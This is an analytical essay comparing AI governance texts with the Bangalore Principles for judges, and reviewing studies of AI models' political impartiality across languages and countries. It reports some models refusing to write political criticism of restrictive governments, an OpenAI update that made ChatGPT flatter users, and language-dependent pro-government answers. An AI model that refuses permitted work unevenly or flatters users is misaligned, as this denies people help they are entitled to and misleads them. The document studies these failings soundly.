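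UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, reached many more countries. Its 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI on 23 November 2021, although the United States had left the organisation by then. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes its implementation as voluntary. China accepted the Recommendation, which opposes using AI for mass surveillance, but there is little sign that it has restrained Chinese policing.

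The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI and human rights in May 2024, which will bind the states that ratify it. Eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Japan and Uruguay, helped to negotiate it, but China, India and the African states did not. The treaty lets each government decide whether to apply its obligations directly to companies or to address companies' conduct through other measures. So far, the only AI texts that nearly all governments accept are non-binding.

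The AI summits have produced only declarations. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. A year later, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which was voluntary and focused on spreading AI's benefits.

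In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every state. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the forum's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set out four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency.

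The delegations differed on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China (which speaks for most developing countries) did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The omission is weak evidence of opposition, since Japan has signed the Council of Europe's treaty. But EJIL: Talk! found only one theme that could support real commitments, and it concerned access to the technology rather than how AI should behave.

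Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) adds that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. The meeting did not produce implementable rules. Its next session is in New York in May 2027.

### Five points of comparison with the judges

The judges' process differed from those behind AI guidelines in ways that affect how much weight the resulting agreement deserves. The table compares it with the processes behind UNESCO's Recommendation, which more governments have accepted than any other AI text, and OpenAI's Model Spec, an example of a developer's norms.

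| Question | Bangalore Principles | UNESCO Recommendation | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Chief justices and their coordinator | A group of 24 experts, then government negotiators | OpenAI's staff |
| Had they done the job it governs? | Yes | Some of the experts had worked on AI, but few of the negotiators | They build assistants, but nobody has worked as one |
| Did outsiders revise it? | Yes, judges mainly from civil-law countries | Yes, governments negotiated changes to the experts' draft | Only indirectly, through comments that OpenAI could reject |
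| Does it reach the level of conduct? | Yes, in 41 rules | Seldom, because most of it concerns government policy | Yes, with worked examples |
| Who enforces it? | National judiciaries that adopt it | Nobody, though states report on their progress | OpenAI |

The Bangalore Principles contained rules exact enough to disagree about, and outsiders had the power to change those rules. The AI texts each have only one of these features. Governments could change UNESCO's text, but it offers little guidance on how to answer a particular user. The Model Spec covers such answers in detail, but outsiders have no vote on it.

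Experience of the job also matters, because a judge who read the draft rule on recusal could remember cases where it would have helped or caused trouble. Nobody can review a rule for AI assistants in quite that way, though mediators, reference librarians and encyclopedia editors have done parts of an assistant's work.

People who write the rules for their own profession may make them too lenient. The judges had a good reason to take that risk, because a government that wrote their rules could use them to control the courts. AI companies can similarly argue that a government could use AI rules for censorship, but they may also want lenient rules for commercial reasons.

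### Does Mittelstadt's argument still hold?

By 2019 several reviewers had noticed that AI guidelines resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that developers might not be able to make such principles work as doctors had, because medicine had four advantages that AI development lacked.

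Medicine has a common aim that AI development lacks. Doctors disagree about what health is, but they all owe a duty to the patient. AI companies owe their main duties to shareholders, and the people a system affects may want opposite things from it. The companies' duties have changed only a little. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public's interests against the shareholders', but an ordinary user can't sue the directors for getting the balance wrong.

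Medicine also has a long professional history, in which terrible failures prompted new rules. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and American abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to the Belmont Report of 1978. AI developers are starting to build a similar history. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and publicly explained what had gone wrong. But no professional body could require OpenAI's competitors to apply that lesson.

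The third advantage was a set of tested methods for putting principles into practice, such as ethics committees and detailed codes. This part of the argument has held up least well, because developers now write detailed norms, train models on them and measure the results, which no medical school can do as thoroughly with its students. However, Mittelstadt also argued that agreement on a principle does not justify the particular rules that people derive from it. Better training does not answer this objection, because the assistant still learns the company's own idea of fairness, only more reliably.

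The last advantage is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose a licence and owe the patient compensation, while developers in 2019 faced few comparable sanctions outside data protection law. Europe's AI Act now adds fines, but individual developers still need no licence, and someone who gets a biased answer about a border has nothing like a malpractice claim. Accountability may matter most of the four advantages, because a research review that Mittelstadt cites found that codes had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations actively enforced them.

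His argument therefore still mostly holds, though he slightly overstates the agreement within medicine. Doctors who accept all four principles disagree about assisted dying, and he concedes that the principles have not been a complete success.

Judges are more like doctors than like AI developers. Long before 2001, they had a shared task, generations of rulings on bias, and higher courts to correct their mistakes. So when they agreed on "impartiality", they already knew a good deal about what it required in a courtroom. AI developers have much less shared practice behind the word "fairness", so their agreement on it means less.

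### Asking people in many countries

Some organisations have tried to base AI norms on public opinion instead of experts' principles. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

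The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches participants' views, because OpenAI had previously trained the model on data about human preferences. OpenAI adopted some of the changes drawn from the participants' answers, postponed others and rejected the rest.

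The participants never had to read the Spec, and OpenAI did not check its proposed changes with them. The European judges who reviewed the Bangalore Draft had the whole text and could ask why a rule was necessary. OpenAI's method is much better for finding out which answers people like than which rules they would accept.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published about 15,000 of the participants' criteria for a good answer, covering 986 prompts. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion for it is to give the relevant Islamic context, another is to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it, and a third is to mention the drawbacks for women. The researchers also made a shorter list for each prompt, with at most four compatible criteria. The short list for Senegal includes a neutral tone and a mention of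 gender equality, but omits religion. The judges at The Hague also often dealt with disagreement by leaving the subject out. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, surveys people more regularly. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with over 6,000 people in 70 countries. About 55 per cent trusted AI chatbots, but only 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. In a round on AI agents, described in the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, nearly half wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most held the builders primarily accountable. These results support having rules but give little guidance on what the rules should be.

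The project is also trying to turn the answers into tests of AI models. Agnew, its research director, says such a test checks how well a model predicts a particular group's views. Views can differ sharply by region. For example, respondents in Arabic-speaking regions firmly rejected the idea that AI might be conscious, while southern Europeans were more open to it.

The project describes its samples as representative of the world. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) tests this by comparing each group's share of the sample, *p*, with its share of the world's population, *q*. The score is 1 − ½ Σ|*p* − *q*|, summed over the groups, so a perfect match scores 1. The seven rounds averaged 0.83 by continent, but 0.34 when the groups were combinations of country, sex and age. At that level, about two-thirds of the sample would have to belong to different groups to match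 the world. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score only about 0.79, because there are 2,699 groups.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a larger study of fewer countries, surveyed representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants compared answers to everyday questions, such as how to get over stage fright. The answers reflected different values, such as individualism or collectivism. Participants' preferences varied more than the answers of the 21 language models studied.

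Even a perfect sample would favour the larger country on a question between countries, such as Kashmir, because Hadfield and Konya give every person equal weight. They present this as a defensible default but not the only one. At the Hague meeting, Norway and Brazil sent one judge each despite their different populations. That approach suits a dispute between communities better, although somebody has to decide which communities are represented.

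### What a counterpart of the Hague meeting would need

A counterpart of the Hague meeting would first need a draft specific enough to debate, since hardly anyone would object to another list of values. Someone could compare developers' norms documents, as Nihal Jayawickrama compared judicial codes, and extract the rules that recur. One might be that an assistant should describe a disputed border the same way to everyone, and another that it should disclose its maker's financial interest in an answer.

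Most of the reviewers should come from different places than the drafters, and some should have done parts of an assistant's job. An Indian mediator and a Kenyan broadcaster might notice problems that an engineer in San Francisco would miss. The group would also have to be small. The UN Dialogue could host it and receive its text, but 4,200 people cannot draft a rule together. Only nine national judges revised the Bangalore Draft.

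These reviewers would need real power over the text, as the European judges had. Developers could promise in advance to adopt the reviewers' changes or publish their reasons for refusing.

Participants in the meeting should also have to write actual answers. Indian and Pakistani reviewers could probably agree quickly that an answer about Kashmir should be balanced. If they could not agree on the answer itself, that result would be more useful than another declaration.

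National law would probably be the hardest subject. Chinese developers could not promise a neutral answer about Taiwan in products they offer in mainland China. In 2001 the judges solved a milder version of this problem by stating that their text did not override national codes. The same exception for AI would let an assistant take a government's side on the questions where users most need impartiality. A narrower exception might let an assistant withhold an answer where the law requires it, as long as it tells the user it is doing so, though Beijing might reject even that. Chinese developers could still accept the full rule for products they offer abroad, including in Nairobi and Lima.

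## Whether AI systems are equally impartial across languages and countries

An assistant can fall short of its developer's published norms, just as judges can ignore a code their court has adopted. Researchers can test whether its answers follow those norms, but "equally impartial" can mean at least three things, and an assistant might be equally impartial in one sense but not another.

### Three standards

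An assistant meets the same-answer standard if it tells everyone the same thing, whatever language they write in and wherever they live. It meets the same-method standard if it handles every question by the same procedure, though its answers may differ where the facts or the law differ. It meets the acceptance standard if people on each side of a dispute agree that its answer is fair.

A Muslim woman in Cairo and a woman in Oslo who ask what they will inherit should get different answers, because different inheritance laws apply to them. An assistant that answers both correctly meets the same-method standard but not the same-answer standard. An assistant that backed India's claim to Kashmir in every language would meet the same-answer standard but still be partial.

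The Bangalore Principles hold judges to the same method, which is to decide on the facts and the law without favour, but no rule requires courts in two countries to reach the same result. The Principles also contain a mild form of the acceptance standard, because they require a judge to withdraw if a reasonable observer might see bias.

The Bangalore Principles sensibly do not require litigants to find a ruling fair. In a study published in 1985, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre. Each group thought the coverage was biased against its own side.

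### Scoring a pair of replies

The usual test of political impartiality is to give a model the same request from opposing sides. eWeek's *Anthropic*, an article on Anthropic's version of the test, gives an example in which one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare, and the other that it weakens healthcare.

Suppose the model writes three detailed paragraphs for the first request and a few bullet points for the second. A second AI model then grades the two replies on even-handedness, opposing perspectives, and refusals. The pair scores badly on even-handedness because one side got a much better argument. The score for opposing perspectives depends on whether each reply acknowledges the other side, for instance with a sentence beginning "However". The refusal score is perfect because the model did what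 both users asked, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed the bias.

This method is convenient because nobody has to decide whether the act improved healthcare, but for the same reason it can reward false balance. If the evidence strongly favours one side, a model that argues both sides equally well gets full marks even if it gives readers the wrong impression.

Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a check on 250 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

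### The developers' own results

In November 2025 Anthropic published even-handedness scores for six models, based on 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts covered 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays and funny stories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

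The ranking is less reliable than it looks. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation) that told it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The grader was also a Claude model, although it agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise reached 85 per cent agreement. The high agreement between the two AI graders suggests that they are consistent, but both may make the same errors.

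A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had described a different design. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One version of the question about the US border includes the phrase "racist border militarization", while another begins "Our country is being invaded". The model should answer all five objectively. A grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's anger, stating political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

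Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, with charged liberal questions producing more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies showed any political bias, partly because most people don't ask about politics.

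Anthropic's and OpenAI's results provide little evidence of how impartially their models treat users outside the United States. Anthropic's test mainly covered current American politics. OpenAI began with American English and reported, without giving figures, that early results showed the same main kinds of bias in other regions. Those kinds of bias could still be more common in Urdu conversations than in English ones.

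Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3 per cent for even-handedness on the same test without a system prompt, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. The improvement came on requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user of a position. Anthropic gives no breakdown by language, so the higher score still mostly measures even-handedness on American disputes.

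Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of six models conducted in connection with Sweden's 2026 election. The models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish issues. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral, and compared the results with the parties' positions. Most models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

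Grok had been among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test. Both results could be true of the same version of Grok, because a model can argue well for whichever side a user chooses and still lean one way when the user leaves the choice open. The Swedish result also depends on where the Swedish parties stand, and the same texts about gender might be far from the middle in Riyadh.

### One question in several languages

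In an early study from 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's answers to opinion survey questions with those of people in different countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not necessarily bring the answers closer to the opinions of that language's speakers.

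Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe, rather than give opinions on, 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, as an ordinary user might ask about Edward Snowden. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how favourably the writer seemed to regard the person.

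The models rated people differently depending on the language. In English, French and Spanish, the ratings were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. In Chinese they were more favourable to people who supported the Chinese government, and in Russian they were more critical of the West. The region where a model was made had a similar effect, which added to the effect of language. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians much higher than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. However, each model rated its own writing, so some of the difference could come from how it uses the rating scale in each language.

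A newer study, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), separates the effects of language, model and topic. It tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, democracy and public transport. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten neutral ones. The study then trained a simple classifier to separate the supporting passages from the opposing ones, and used it to place the neutral passages on the scale between them. Their average position is the model's "neutral point". If that point is halfway between the two sides in English but close to the supporting side in Thai, what the model writes as neutral differs between the two languages.

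Language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation in neutral points, and the choice of model for only 12 per cent. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer could not fix the problem with a single adjustment for each language. The models also shifted in similar ways. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh's pattern with a correlation of 0.61, which suggests a cause common to the companies.

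Systematic variation was only 12 per cent of the total. The other 88 per cent came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language, so rewording a request can matter more than translating it. All the models received the same translations, so an awkward phrase in Swahili could have shifted all their results together. When Amayuelas and colleagues swapped near-synonyms within a language to test the effect of wording, the neutral point moved by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for a change of language. Translation might explain part of the effect but probably not all of it.

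Another difficulty is that each model's scale is based on its own writing. If a model argues against immigration less forcefully in Thai than in English, its neutral point can shift between the two languages even though its neutral passages make the same points in both. That would still be a kind of uneven treatment, but it would affect people who want help arguing rather than those who want a balanced account.

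The study also checked for this kind of unevenness by giving a grader matched passages for and against each position. The grader judged 14.5 per cent of the pairs uneven, and in those pairs the supporting side got better treatment more than eleven times as often as the opposing side. Every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change.

Switzerland offers a cleaner comparison, because voters there decide on the same national proposals in four languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote.

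| Model | Same answer in all four languages | Lowest share of yes votes | Highest share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 46% (Italian and Romansh) | 48% (German and French) |
| Claude | 93.8% | 46% (French) | 50% (German and Italian) |
| Qwen | 83.3% | 45% (German) | 52% (French) |
| Grok | 83.3% | 6% (German) | 17% (French) |
| DeepSeek | 81.2% | 54% (German) | 60% (French) |
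| Command A | 77.1% | 40% (Italian) | 54% (Romansh) |
| Llama | 58.3% | 54% (French) | 94% (Italian) |
| Mistral | 50.0% | 17% (German) | 82% (Romansh) |

Mistral's figure for Romansh is unreliable because the model refused to answer 42 per cent of the questions in that language. Only Llama and Mistral had statistically significant differences between languages, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

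Grok's row shows that it opposed most proposals in every language. A model that nearly always votes no will usually give the same answer in each language, so meeting the same-answer standard in this way is no evidence that it weighed the arguments fairly.

Border disputes are probably the hardest subject. Amayuelas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch, in which models' multiple-choice answers about disputed territory changed with the language used. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a design that suits such cases, putting a dispute to a model in the language of each country involved, such as Turkish and Greek for the Aegean islands. For Kashmir, this design would compare answers in Hindi and Urdu.

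### Where the differences come from

One explanation is that models learn from whatever people have been able to publish in each language. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies to test this. The researchers first looked for state-coordinated media in open training data, then ran training experiments, audited commercial models and compared countries. They found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

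The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, which is why the training experiments matter. In an example from the research, reported in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT was asked in English whether China is a democracy and replied that it is not generally considered one. Asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, and a government that censors newspapers for its own citizens may be influencing chatbots unintentionally.

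Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, instead traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage when a company shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. On this account, the language of the prompt amplifies the bias but doesn't create it. Both explanations could be partly right. They suggest different remedies, since a company directly controls its own post-training but can do little about what Chinese newspapers print.

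Answers can also differ between countries when the language stays the same. The Oversight Board, Meta's appeals body, tested this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). It asked ten models, in English and from an Australian internet address, for political criticism such as protest flyers and satirical poems. The requests concerned both countries that tolerate criticism, such as Chile and Japan, and countries that punish it, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia.

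According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about tolerant countries and about 34 per cent of requests about restrictive ones. ABC News reports that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising President Trump or King Charles but not one criticising Thailand's king or China's leader.

This fails the same-method standard. An Australian writing about Thailand from Brisbane is outside Thai courts' jurisdiction, so Thai law gives no reason to refuse. The board could not determine the cause, but suggested that models might have absorbed bias from training data or that companies might be avoiding legal risk. A judge who went easier on powerful litigants because they might retaliate would not be independent.

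### Whether people on each side accept the answers

Most of these tests use software to judge impartiality. Harrison (2025) describes an American study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford University and two co-authors instead asked people to judge answers on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. This is stronger evidence than complaints from Republicans alone, because Democrats had less reason to object.

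None of these studies asked people in several countries whether an answer was neutral. OpenAI's exercise in 19 countries and the five-country survey of everyday questions asked which answers people preferred, and people may prefer an answer because it takes their side. Amayuelas and colleagues used human raters to check their scale, but only three, who covered four of the 16 languages.

A direct test would be to show the same answer about Kashmir to people in India and Pakistan, in their own languages. Each person would say whether it favoured a side and whether it left out their own side's best argument. The 1985 experiment suggests that both groups would complain. If each group thought the answer favoured the other country, the result would be tolerable, though it would not prove the answer fair. If Indians and Pakistanis agreed that it favoured India, the developer should change it.

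### Failed norm or local application?

Some differences between languages may be reasonable. Tuvalu's judges have a rule about land that belongs to kin groups, and nobody thinks it makes them less impartial than judges in Norway. Amayuelas and colleagues similarly accept that a model writing about public transport in Portuguese may discuss different institutions than it would in Chinese. An assistant whose answers differ between languages may be applying the same norm of impartiality to different circumstances, or it may be breaking that norm more in some languages than in others.

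Researchers could vary language and country separately to test whether an assistant is adapting to a user's country or changing its views with the language. Suppose a user in Delhi gets the same account of Indian election law in Hindi and English, while a user in Lahore who writes in English gets an account of Pakistani law. That would suggest the assistant is adapting to the country, especially if people in both places found the answers fair. If the user in Delhi gets a different view of the same policy after switching from English to Hindi, the assistant is failing to be impartial. Language is a poor guide to where someone lives, since people write Spanish in Madrid, Buenos Aires and Los Angeles.

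On the evidence so far, failure is the better explanation for most of the differences. The Swiss test kept the country and the proposals the same, yet half of Mistral's answers changed with the language. Imitating the neighbours' votes does not help a voter in Geneva who asks about a national law and wants to know about the law, even though French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently. This would be hard to excuse in a judge too, because Rule 5.1 of the Principles lists national origin and "other like causes" among its irrelevant grounds, though it does not list language.

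If the shifts were cultural adaptation, they should also match the values of those cultures. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the shifts they found with measures of cultural values and found no match beyond chance. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports shifts of about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass across 14 languages but does not treat them as proof of culturally adapted reasoning. Waight and colleagues did find a pattern that follows a national condition, government control of the press, but that is a poor reason for an assistant to change its answer.

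*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the shifts are unstable. The researchers gave models a questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, first neutrally and then while they played supporters of five Argentine political movements. Qwen-2.5 showed no clear shift between languages until it played some of these roles, while Mistral Large's clear shifts disappeared when it did. If the models were adapting sensibly to Spanish speakers, the shifts should be more predictable.

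The Swiss results also suggest that much of the inconsistency is avoidable. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on nearly every proposal, including in Romansh, which only about 40,000 people speak as their main language. However, a yes-or-no vote is easier to keep consistent than a long answer about immigration, and Amayuelas and colleagues found that the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's long answers still shifted with the language.
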